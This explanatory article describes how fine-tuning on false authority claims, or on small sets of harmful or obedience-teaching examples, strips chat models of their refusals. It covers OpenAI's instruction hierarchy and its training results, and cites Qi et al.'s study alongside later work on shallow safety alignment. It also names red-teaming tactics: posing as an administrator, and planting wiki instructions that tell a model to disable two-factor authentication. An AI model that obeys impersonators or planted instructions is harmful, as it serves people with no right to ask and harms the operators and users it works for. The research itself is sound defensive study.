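# Fine-tuning on false claims of authority, and separating training from inference

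## Training, inference and the right to instruct a model

Fine-tuning on false claims of authority is a way to get an AI model to do things for people who have no right to ask for them. Someone supplies training examples in which a person claims special rights, such as those of an administrator or of the company that built the model, and the model obeys. With enough of this training, the model may obey anyone who makes the same claim, or even people who make no claim. The problem concerns chat models like those behind ChatGPT, whose providers give different rights to the different parties who can instruct them. The effect of a false claim depends first on whether the text containing it is used in training.

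### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on numbers inside the function called weights, often many billions of them. To train the model, a program runs it on some text, measures how badly it predicted the text, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Providers do this first on an enormous body of general text and then on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour they want. The second stage turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

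Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. The provider's servers feed in the text so far, pick the next token using the model's probabilities, append it, and repeat until the answer is complete. This process doesn't change the weights. The tenth answer in a chat may look very different from the first, but only because the model computes it from a longer text. That text, called the context, consists of instructions from the provider or the application, the earlier messages, and any documents or search results that someone has added. Two people using the same model at the same moment share the same weights but have different contexts, and neither chat affects the other.

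A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because its answers depend on the transcript. If a user mentions being a nurse, for example, the answers become more clinical. The transcript is separate from the model's weights, so a conversation can continue on a different model. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

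Memory features can affect later conversations without any training. ChatGPT can carry notes about a user, or the user's standing instructions, from one chat to the next by putting the stored text into the new chat's context. If the user deletes a note, the model no longer receives it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory and custom instructions among the features of the product, as distinct from the model.

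### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Some providers sell it as a service. The customer sends the examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the resulting model. OpenAI, which is now withdrawing its service, describes the procedure in public guides.

The customer starts with a file in which each line holds one conversation, with a prompt and the answer the customer wants the model to give. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file needs at least 10 examples; the company sees improvements with 50 to 100 and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer then uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts a training job. OpenAI's service offered three sizes of GPT-4.1 as base models.

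The job measures how far the model is from giving the desired answers. Write θ for the weights, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the desired answer. The loss on that example is

L(θ) = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ]

where each p is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the desired token, given the prompt and the desired tokens before it. Suppose the answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the three terms come to about 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, for a loss of 2.41. A model that was certain of every desired token would have a loss of zero.

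Then comes the gradient step. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. The training program moves every weight a short distance the other way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Just before the model turns its output into probabilities, it has a raw score for each possible token. The slope of the loss with respect to the desired token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. With respect to any other token's score, the slope is that token's own probability. If the model already gives the desired token a probability of 0.99, the slope for its score has size 0.01, and the score barely changes. At a probability of 0.01, the size is 0.99, close to the maximum. Examples to which the model gives a low probability therefore tend to change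 it most, at least early in training. If a model would almost certainly decline a request and the file contains a compliant answer to it, the correction is large.

According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, customers can adjust the number of epochs (full passes through the training file), the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update of its weights) and the learning rate multiplier, which scales the size of the updates. They can also switch off training on chosen assistant messages in a conversation, so that an earlier answer serves only as context for a later one.

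OpenAI's sample fine-tuning job teaches a model to call a weather tool. The file contains ten questions about the weather in ten American cities, each with the correct tool call. The job ran for 10 epochs with a batch size of 1, which makes 100 updates. It trained on 1,700 tokens in all and finished about fifteen minutes after its creation. That is very little text for changing a large model's behaviour, though the goal was also modest. As a rough rule, OpenAI expects a similar gain each time the customer doubles the number of examples, so going from 50 to 100 should help about as much as going from 100 to 200.

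Fine-tuning produces a customer copy, a version of the model that only the customer who ordered it can use. The copy has its own identifier, beginning with "ft:", which the customer's software uses in place of the base model's name. The shared model, which serves all of the provider's users, does not change. A customer can also start a new fine-tuning job from an existing copy, so changes can build up over several rounds.

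This arithmetic doesn't involve checking whether the prompt is true. The prompt x enters the loss only as text on which the probabilities depend. If x contains an authority claim, meaning text whose author claims special rights, the training program processes honest and false claims the same way, strengthening whatever connection between prompt and answer reduces the loss.

Models also pick up habits the customer never meant to teach. If a model offers to schedule meetings when it can't, OpenAI advises the customer to look for training examples that taught it to claim such abilities. If 60% of the answers in the file are refusals and only 5% should be, the fine-tuned model will probably refuse too much. A model trained on a file with no refusals will presumably refuse too little.

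A long prompt full of examples can also shift a model's answers, but only while the prompt is there. Fine-tuning uses "many more examples than can fit in a prompt", according to OpenAI's *How to fine-tune chat models*. OpenAI recommends repeating the best instructions in every training example, but says customers can leave them out and still get good results with more examples, because the model then learns "entirely through demonstration". Someone reading a later chat might find nothing in its context that explains the model's behaviour.

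### Roles and unauthorised behaviour

Chat models read their context as a series of messages, each labeled with a role that identifies its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, such as a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. The role is set by the application rather than generated by the model.

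These labels matter because instructions conflict, and each provider needs a ranking of whose instructions prevail, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction's rank depends on the type of message that contains it. If someone types "I am the developer" in a user message, that message has only a user's authority, even if the claim is true. Real developers can put their instructions in the developer message. This rule slightly inconveniences some honest people, but it means the model does not have to judge who is telling the truth. The model would struggle to do so, because when developers build on OpenAI's models, it cannot even tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

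Unauthorised behaviour is behaviour that the provider's rules do not allow the person asking to obtain. Some behaviour, such as help with making a bomb, is off limits to both developers and users. Other behaviour is allowed for only one of them. Suppose the shop's developer message allows the chatbot to approve refunds up to a fixed sum. The developer can raise that limit, but a customer who gets a larger refund by posing as the shop's manager has obtained unauthorised behaviour, even though a refund is not harmful in itself. Much unusual behaviour is authorised. For example, OpenAI says the model should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted, because the user's explicit request outranks the model's default against abuse.

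OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since the 2025 version, most recently on October 29, 2026. In the new text, OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the model within the bounds set by both, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The blogger thezvi compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

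A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October, it acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI had earlier given several reasons for such gaps, including that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's deference to the right party, because that deference is learned and stored in the same weights that fine-tuning adjusts.

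### Three places where a false claim can act

The consequences of a false authority claim differ greatly depending on whether it appears in the context window of a current chat, in a fine-tuning file, or in the logs and ratings that a provider later uses for training.

| Where the claim sits | What it can change | How long the effect lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The answers in that chat; no weights | Until the claim drops out of the context, or longer if a memory feature stores it | The person in the chat, and the same person's later chats if memory is on |
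| Fine-tuning file | The weights of a customer copy | Until the customer stops using the copy or the provider retires its base model | The customer and everyone who uses an application built on the copy |
| Logs or ratings used for training | The weights of a later shared model | Until the provider rolls the version back or trains the effect away | Every user of that version |

A claim of authority made in a chat may drop out of the model's context sooner than the user expects. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, OpenAI truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant material. Users may not know which parts remain, and someone relying on a claim made two hundred messages earlier might have to repeat it.

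A customer copy lasts much longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that fine-tuned models keep running until their base models retire. The weather-tool copy in the sample job was made from GPT-4.1 nano in May 2025. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of that model, so a copy made on the same day as the sample could have run for more than seventeen months. During that time, it could have served people who had no part in the training and didn't know it had happened.

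The customer already has a developer's rights over its own copy of the model, so a customer who plants false claims of authority in a training file usually wants something the provider's limits forbid. But false claims can also get into a file without the customer intending it. OpenAI suggests logged data as one source of training examples. If a business trained on transcripts of its support chats, and in some of them a user had successfully posed as an administrator, it would be training its copy to accept such claims. This would benefit an end user who never had access to the fine-tuning service.

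Logs and ratings offer the widest reach but probably the least control, since one person's contributions are mixed with those of many others. Providers do use feedback from users. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. The wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI trained the model on that feedback or only used it to decide what to fix. A planted claim could directly affect the weights only if the feedback was used as training data.

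A provider that notices a bad change to a shared model can reverse it quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The company had meant only to improve the length of the answers. A change in whom the model obeys might not raise any content flags, and could then persist until the next version, or beyond it if the provider trained that version on the same data.

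## Repeated claims of authority within a conversation

Suppose a shopper tells a store's chatbot that she is the manager and can approve any refund. Her message changes the model's context but not its weights. Whether she gets the refund depends largely on how strongly the model's training makes it favor the store's instructions over hers.

### The order of authority

In September 2025 OpenAI settled on this order of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user, guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. OpenAI can change system rules through system messages, for example to suit a particular product or the user's age. Guidelines are defaults that an instruction can override without mentioning them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

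The October 2026 revision kept this hierarchy but moved one principle within it. Controlling side effects, such as deleted files or sent emails, was a root rule in the 2025 edition. Infobae reported that it is now a user-level principle with clearer guidance on authorisation. Users can normally override user-level rules, so an ordinary user may now have more say over such actions without claiming special authority.

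Some text has no authority, including, in the 2025 edition, the model's own earlier messages, tool output, quoted passages, images and attached files. Instructions inside such text count only as information unless someone with authority tells the model to follow them. In OpenAI's example, a company called Acme forbids free shipping in its developer message. Acme also quotes a customer's communication preferences there and tells the chatbot to follow them only on matters of style. In the quoted text, the customer asks for a thank-you line at the end of every answer and any shipping discount they want. The chatbot should add the thank-you line and still charge for shipping.

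To decide which instructions apply, the model should first collect candidates from the Model Spec and the unquoted text of the messages, and rank each one by where it appears. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, have been replaced by a later message of the same rank, or look like mistakes. Repeating an instruction doesn't raise its rank. The shopper's tenth message can replace what she asked for in her first, but it is still a user message. OpenAI also wants the model to keep lower-ranking text, including its own earlier answers, from affecting how it interprets higher-ranking rules.

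Even successfully posing as OpenAI should do little to help someone get a model to break root rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a genuine system message announces a special testing mode and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse a request that breaks a root rule.

The latest revision puts more weight on judgement. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. That could help with honest requests that no rule covers. But even a model with better judgement can't determine who is typing if the context lacks that information.

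Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses a public document to train them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and includes a warning that Claude might not always live up to them. The wording of a chat message can't show who sent it, so a message written in Anthropic's name raises the same difficulty as one written in OpenAI's.

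### Typed claims and role markers

If an administrator and an impostor type the same sentence in the same context, the model receives identical input and computes identical probabilities. It can't obey the administrator and refuse the impostor except by chance. Any permission the model grants in response to that sentence is therefore available to anyone who can type it.

OpenAI applies this reasoning to political persuasion. If a man gives his age and some details of his life and asks the model to persuade him to change his vote, the model should offer only general arguments. Otherwise anyone could pretend to be a particular person and get material for manipulating that person.

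Role labels are better evidence than typed claims, because the application sets them and sends them separately from the message text. Software then turns the conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each message begins and which role it has. If the software is well built, whatever the shopper types becomes ordinary tokens, even text that looks like a marker. A person reading the transcript might confuse that text with a real marker, but the model receives different tokens for each.

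A marker shows only how text reached the model. If a developer's program pastes a shopper's email into the developer message, the email arrives with a developer's rank. OpenAI advises developers to put such material in a block marked as untrusted or in a structured data format. It warns that otherwise the model may find it extremely difficult to distinguish malicious instructions in the material from the developer's own. Developers can also send "assistant" messages that the model never generated, so a transcript that shows the chatbot accepting someone as an administrator doesn't prove that it did.

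A store that wants managers to approve larger refunds can have them sign in. Its software checks the account and writes the higher limit into the developer message.

Markers are still weaker than a password check, which is a fixed rule in a program. A marker is more input to the same function that processes the shopper's words. The model gives the marker weight only because it was trained to, and other text in the context can influence the model in the opposite direction.

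### Examples in the context

In-context learning is a change in a model's answers that comes from examples in its context, without any change to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains four complaints, each followed by a one-word label such as "late" or "damaged", and then a fifth complaint. The model will probably answer with one word, though nobody trained it on this particular task. Write c for the examples and x for the new complaint, with θ for the weights as before. The probability of an answer y is then

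p(y | c, x; θ)

Adding or removing c changes this probability but not θ. Once the examples are no longer in the context, the probability is p(y | x; θ), the same as if nobody had supplied them. Fine-tuning on the examples would have changed θ.

Earlier exchanges in a chat can also act as examples. If the chatbot has treated the shopper as the manager three times, doing so a fourth time fits the pattern. Many examples of compliance can weaken a model's refusals. A new chat starts without the pattern, unless a memory feature carries part of it over or the provider has trained on the stored conversation.

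Providers can't easily remove this effect, because developers routinely rely on it to specify a format or tone by putting a few examples in a prompt. A provider would want the model to follow examples for format and tone but ignore them when deciding who has which rights, and only training can teach it the difference.

### Ten claims from one person

Repeated claims can look like strong evidence if a reader counts each one separately. In a hypothetical service with a million users, 100 are administrators. If 3% of the administrators and 1% of the other users claim to be administrators, the service receives 3 true claims and 9,999 false ones. A user who makes the claim therefore has a 3 in 10,002 chance, or about 0.03%, of being an administrator. This is three times the 0.01% chance for a user picked at random, but still very low.

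Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, extends this to ten claims:

odds after the claims = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀

Here rᵢ is how many times more likely an administrator is to make claim i than a non-administrator, given the claims before it. Before any claims, the odds that the user is an administrator are 1 to 9,999. If all ten claims count as independent evidence, each rᵢ is 3 and their product is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The odds become 59,049 to 9,999, a probability of about 86%. Eight claims would give about 40%, and nine about 66%.

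That calculation doesn't work for one user who types the same sentence ten times, though it might for ten people with separate knowledge of the user who each vouched for her without consulting the others. After the first claim, an impostor can repeat it as easily as an administrator can, so r₂ to r₁₀ are all 1. The product is 3, and the chance stays at about 0.03%.

Repetition could even count against her. If the chatbot has pointed her to a sign-in page, a real administrator would probably go there. If an administrator is only 0.8 times as likely as an impostor to make each repeat, ten claims would leave about a 0.004% chance that she is an administrator, lower than the 0.01% before she made any claim. Passing a sign-in check would be far stronger evidence. If the check admits every administrator and one impostor in a million, passing it once raises the chance to about 99%.

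A language model won't necessarily give the claims the weight they deserve according to the calculation, because learning to predict the next token doesn't guarantee that it will discount a claim it has already read nine times.

### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced the "instruction hierarchy", a policy for ranking instructions by role, and trained a model to follow it. The policy ranked the provider's system message first, then the user's message, then output from tools. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user.

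Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer training method from OpenAI. They define the ranking with sets of answers. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from system. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that intersection contains at least one answer
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, so the formula discards the user's request. If the user asks for a reply in German, some answers satisfy both, so the formula keeps the request. Taken literally, the formula would also discard a harmless request if the same user made a forbidden one. OpenAI's Acme example is stricter, since the chatbot must refuse the discount and keep the thank-you line.

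Training a model to follow this ranking is hard. A model that breaks a rule may have failed because the task was too difficult, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly, and a model can do well on secrecy tasks by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore kept the tasks easy apart from the conflict, and used short programs to grade the answers. In a typical task, a high-ranking message requires the word "kiwi" in the answer, and a low-ranking message is meant to make the model leave it out. Other tasks combine two to six such requirements. One group of tasks penalises needless refusal. In these, the high-ranking message gives a password and says it is not confidential, and the model fails if it won't reveal it.

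During training, a separate language model without safety guardrails writes the low-ranking messages. It has a limited number of attempts and uses feedback on whether each one worked to revise the next. Its weights never change, so any improvement between attempts comes from the feedback in its context. The model under training then gives several answers to the final message, and the program scores them. Reinforcement learning uses these scores, instead of a file of desired answers, to shift the weights of the model under training toward answers that score well.

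Guo and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5-Mini. The scores below are the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| People adapting their attacks to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |

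The test closest to a false claim of authority used fake system messages that gave the attacker authority. Guo and colleagues kept this type of attack out of training and still found a significant gain in robustness. They also tested the model with a safety policy in the system message, and the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But the model didn't improve at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, and still got about one in seven wrong. This matters more for developers who try to exceed OpenAI's limits than for the shopper.

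People who adapted their attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time after training. Persistence may help them, because chat models usually choose tokens partly at random, so an attempt that fails once may succeed later. If a model had a 94.1% chance of resisting each attempt, it would fail at least once in ten independent attempts about 46% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and few users write messages as carefully as the people and programs that wrote the test attacks. Each training task also has only one slot for the adversarial message, so the training doesn't directly cover a user who repeats the same claim over a long conversation.

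OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and several of the benchmarks are internal. Scores on the public benchmarks mostly improved too. On TensorTrust, the score for following developer instructions over conflicting user instructions rose from 76% to 91%, although that benchmark's lead author, Sam Toyer, also worked on *IH-Challenge*. Guo and colleagues have released their training dataset, so outsiders can try the method on other models. The method may work less well for disputes about a person's rights than for requirements that a program can check. GPT-5-Mini is also an older, small model, and the gains might be different on a flagship such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began rolling out in July 2026.

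### The cost of refusing legitimate instructions

A model could resist every false claim by refusing everyone, so Guo and colleagues also tested tasks in which the instructions only appeared to conflict. GPT-5-Mini's score on their own tasks of this type rose from 79% to 100%, but its training had included very similar tasks. TensorTrust is a better check, and the score there fell from 91% to 90%. The training apparently didn't make the model much more likely to refuse, but the model still failed about one in ten legitimate requests.

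The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation. On questions chosen to represent ChatGPT use, GPT-5-Mini's answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 71% of comparisons before the training and 66% after. A score for how well users would like the model's style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed. Guo and colleagues call the losses slight, but if most chats contain no conflict between instructions, most users would experience the losses without any benefit in their own chats.

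A similar choice arises in the invented service with a million users. If the chatbot refuses all 10,002 people who claim to be administrators, it turns away 9,999 impostors and 3 real administrators. That seems a good tradeoff if the administrators can sign in somewhere else, but otherwise the policy prevents them from doing their work.

Sometimes the model can ask instead of refusing. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should point these out and ask the user to confirm before doing anything. Asking helps here because the user is honest and can check with the IT department. It wouldn't help with a shopper who is pretending to be the manager, because she would just repeat the false claim.

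## How fine-tuning on false claims of authority changes a model

Fine-tuning a store's chatbot on a few dozen transcripts in which shoppers successfully posed as managers can have a broad effect, even though the transcripts are very little text compared with the training that made the chatbot cautious. This is because the weights that produce the answer to one request also help produce the answers to most others.

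### A toy model with two parameters

A model with only two adjustable numbers is enough to show this. Let c be 1 if a request comes with an authority claim and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that the model complies with a request it ought to refuse is

p = sigmoid(b + a·c), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large negative numbers give probabilities close to zero. The parameter b is the model's readiness to comply with anyone, and a is the extra readiness that a claim produces. If the model starts with b = −4 and a = 0, it complies about 1.8% of the time, whether or not the person makes a claim.

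Now train it only on examples in which someone makes a claim and the model complies. The loss on each example is −log p, and since c is always 1, the two slopes are the same:

slope for b = −(1 − p)
slope for a = −(1 − p) · c = −(1 − p)

Every update therefore raises b and a by equal amounts. Every request in the file includes a claim, so the data provide no basis for assigning the whole change to a. The table shows the first three updates at a learning rate of 1 and the point at which the model complies with 95% of claims.

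| Stage of training | b | a | Compliance with a claim | Compliance without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4.00 | 0.00 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| After 1 update | −3.02 | 0.98 | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| After 2 updates | −2.13 | 1.87 | 43.4% | 10.6% |
| After 3 updates | −1.57 | 2.43 | 70.4% | 17.3% |
| At 95% compliance | −0.53 | 3.47 | 95.0% | 37.1% |

We can calculate the last row without simulating the steps. For p to be 95%, b + a must reach ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, which is 6.94 above its starting value. Each parameter contributes half of that rise, so b ends at −0.53. A person who makes no claim now gets unauthorised help with probability sigmoid(−0.53), or about 37%, although no example in the file showed that.

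The size of this spillover depends on how the model represents a claim. If c were 3 instead of 1 when a claim is present, a would move three times as fast as b, and each unit of change in a would have three times the effect of the same change in b. Then b would supply only a tenth of the rise, and compliance without a claim would end at about 3.5%. The 37% therefore illustrates the effect of shared parameters but doesn't predict the result for any real model.

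Real models seem to share changes between prompts in a similar way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree with those on separate test prompts.

### Examples that pair a claim with a refusal

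The store can lower compliance by training the model on examples in which someone makes a claim and the model refuses. The loss on such an example is −log(1 − p), and its slope is p for both parameters, so each update lowers b and a together. Suppose the store trains the model from the last row of the table only on these refusals. Both parameters move back through their earlier values, and by the time compliance with a claim has returned to 1.8%, compliance without one has too.

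If a file contains examples of both compliance and refusal, training settles where p, the probability that the model complies with a claim, equals the share of compliant examples. With equal numbers of each, p settles at 50%. Each parameter has then moved by 2, and the model complies without a claim about 12% of the time. With nine refusals for every compliant example, compliance is 10% with a claim and about 4% without one.

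Fine-tuning on refusals of requests that include no claim of authority changes only b, because c is 0 in those examples. For the model in the last row, this could bring b back to −4 while a stayed at 3.47. The model would then refuse almost everyone who made no claim but comply with 37% of those who did, and a safety test without authority claims would not detect the problem.

### The 2023 experiments

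In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how little training it takes to undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

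The experiments used three kinds of training data. Openly harmful examples paired a harmful request with an answer that fulfilled it. Identity-shifting examples contained nothing harmful but taught the model a new identity defined by obedience. The ordinary data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and from LLaVA-Instruct, a collection for models that process images.

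| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

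Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama-2 on the same ten examples for five epochs updated its weights five times. None of the training requests appeared in the test, so the models had generalised from ten harmful requests to hundreds of others.

The identity-shifting experiment is closer to training on an authority claim. Each of the ten examples either restated the new identity or showed the model carrying out a harmless instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% after 3 epochs to 49.1% after 5 and 87.3% after 10. Llama-2's rose sooner, reaching 54.2% after 3 epochs and peaking at 72.1% after 5.

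These figures also let us directly compare text in the context with text in the training data. Both before and after fine-tuning, the researchers put the same system prompt in front of every request, telling the model to be obedient. Both models had a harmfulness rate of zero with that prompt alone, and the instruction worked only after training. But the test used the same prompt and phrasing as the training, so the 87.3% figure applies to people who use that text and doesn't show how the model would respond to an ordinary request.

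Fine-tuning on ordinary data damaged safety less, but customers who use such data don't intend any damage. Qi's team suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. On Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. The damage also varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the weaker categories in both models.

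If a model becomes less safe after training on chats in which it obeys people who claim to be administrators, some of the change might have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the claims. To isolate the effect of the claims, a researcher would need to train a second copy of the model on similar chats without them.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

A handful of updates can have such a large effect partly because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On the 330 harmful requests from 2023, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

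Even a model without safety training tends to finish a refusal if its answer begins with one. The raw version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its answers with an apology and a refusal and let it complete them, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the raw version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A training process can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its answers.

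To see whether this had happened, the researchers compared the safety-trained and raw models one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log[ P(v) / Q(v) ]

Here P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the raw model assign to token v, and the sum covers every possible next token. If the two models agree, the divergence is zero. In harmful answers, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once an answer has begun to comply, the safety-trained model continues it much as the raw model would.

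A simplified calculation shows why this makes refusals fragile. Suppose a model is already able to write a full harmful answer but has a 2% chance of opening compliantly. If it does open compliantly, it has a 90% chance of going on to give the full answer. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a compliant opening to 95% and leaves the 90% unchanged, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 85.5%.

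Fine-tuning acts most strongly on the first words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples and recorded the loss at each position in the answers. A model that usually refuses such requests gives compliant opening words a very low probability, so the loss and the gradient were largest at the start. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

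The usual training methods make this shallowness likely. People who write example refusals for training don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then change course, so the model gets no practice at doing so. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces the bad openings that would be penalized. Other methods can affect later parts of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models. That result alone doesn't show that the refusals would survive fine-tuning.

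### How an obedient identity differs from openly harmful training

The two kinds of ten-example file produced similar harmfulness rates in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *No Two Devils Alike* that the files change a model in different ways, at least in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the only model they examined. They fine-tuned one copy on ten openly harmful examples and another on the identity-shifting examples from 2023. On a five-point scale, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5. Leaving out the system prompts made little difference, which suggests that the obedience doesn't depend on a system prompt that includes it.

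Leong's team divided a refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful request, beginning to refuse, and completing the refusal. To study recognition, they subtracted the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones:

d = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

The result, d, is a direction in the model's internal space, and a request's position along it indicates whether the model treats the request as harmful. Each layer has its own d, since a language model processes text through many layers in turn. In the original model, position along d separated harmful from harmless requests well from about the 14th layer onward. In the copy with openly harmful training, it became much less accurate after the 19th layer. In the identity-trained copy, it worked almost exactly as well as in the original.

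The identity-trained copy still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but answered the harmful ones anyway. Identity training also shifted the model's activations by about the same amount on harmful and harmless requests, while openly harmful training shifted them much more on harmful ones. This resembles a rise in b, the general readiness to comply, more than a failure to recognize harm.

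In the second stage, both kinds of training lowered the raw scores of words that begin refusals, but openly harmful examples lowered them more, by an average of 7.0 compared with 3.9 for identity-shifting examples. A fall of 7.0 makes a word about 1,100 times less likely relative to a word whose score stays the same, and a fall of 3.9 makes it about 50 times less likely. Both kinds of training also raised the scores of words that begin compliant answers, by about 4 on average.

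For the third stage, the researchers began the models' answers with refusals of various lengths and let the models continue. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the fine-tuned copies gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without one. The identity-trained copy was generally the less safe of the two. A system prompt encouraging safe behaviour helped only a little.

Shallow safety training alone doesn't explain this last result. Raw Llama-2, which had no safety training, usually completed a refusal that someone else had begun, while the identity-trained copy often abandoned one. Besides removing the cautious opening, ten harmless-looking examples had evidently made the model more likely to carry out a request after it had started to decline.

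The effect on unauthorised but harmless requests, such as a shopper asking for an oversized refund, is less clear. Leong's team tested harmful requests, which safety training covers heavily. Whether a refund is unauthorised depends on the store's instructions, and a model may represent that distinction much more weakly than it represents a request for help with a crime.

### Agents made less safe by ordinary training

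Refusals can also weaken when a customer trains a model only to do useful work. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (AAAI 2026), Hahm, Min and colleagues studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Their training data showed agents completing legitimate tasks, with no attempt to teach harmful behaviour. The results for code tasks were as follows.

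| Model | Legitimate tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
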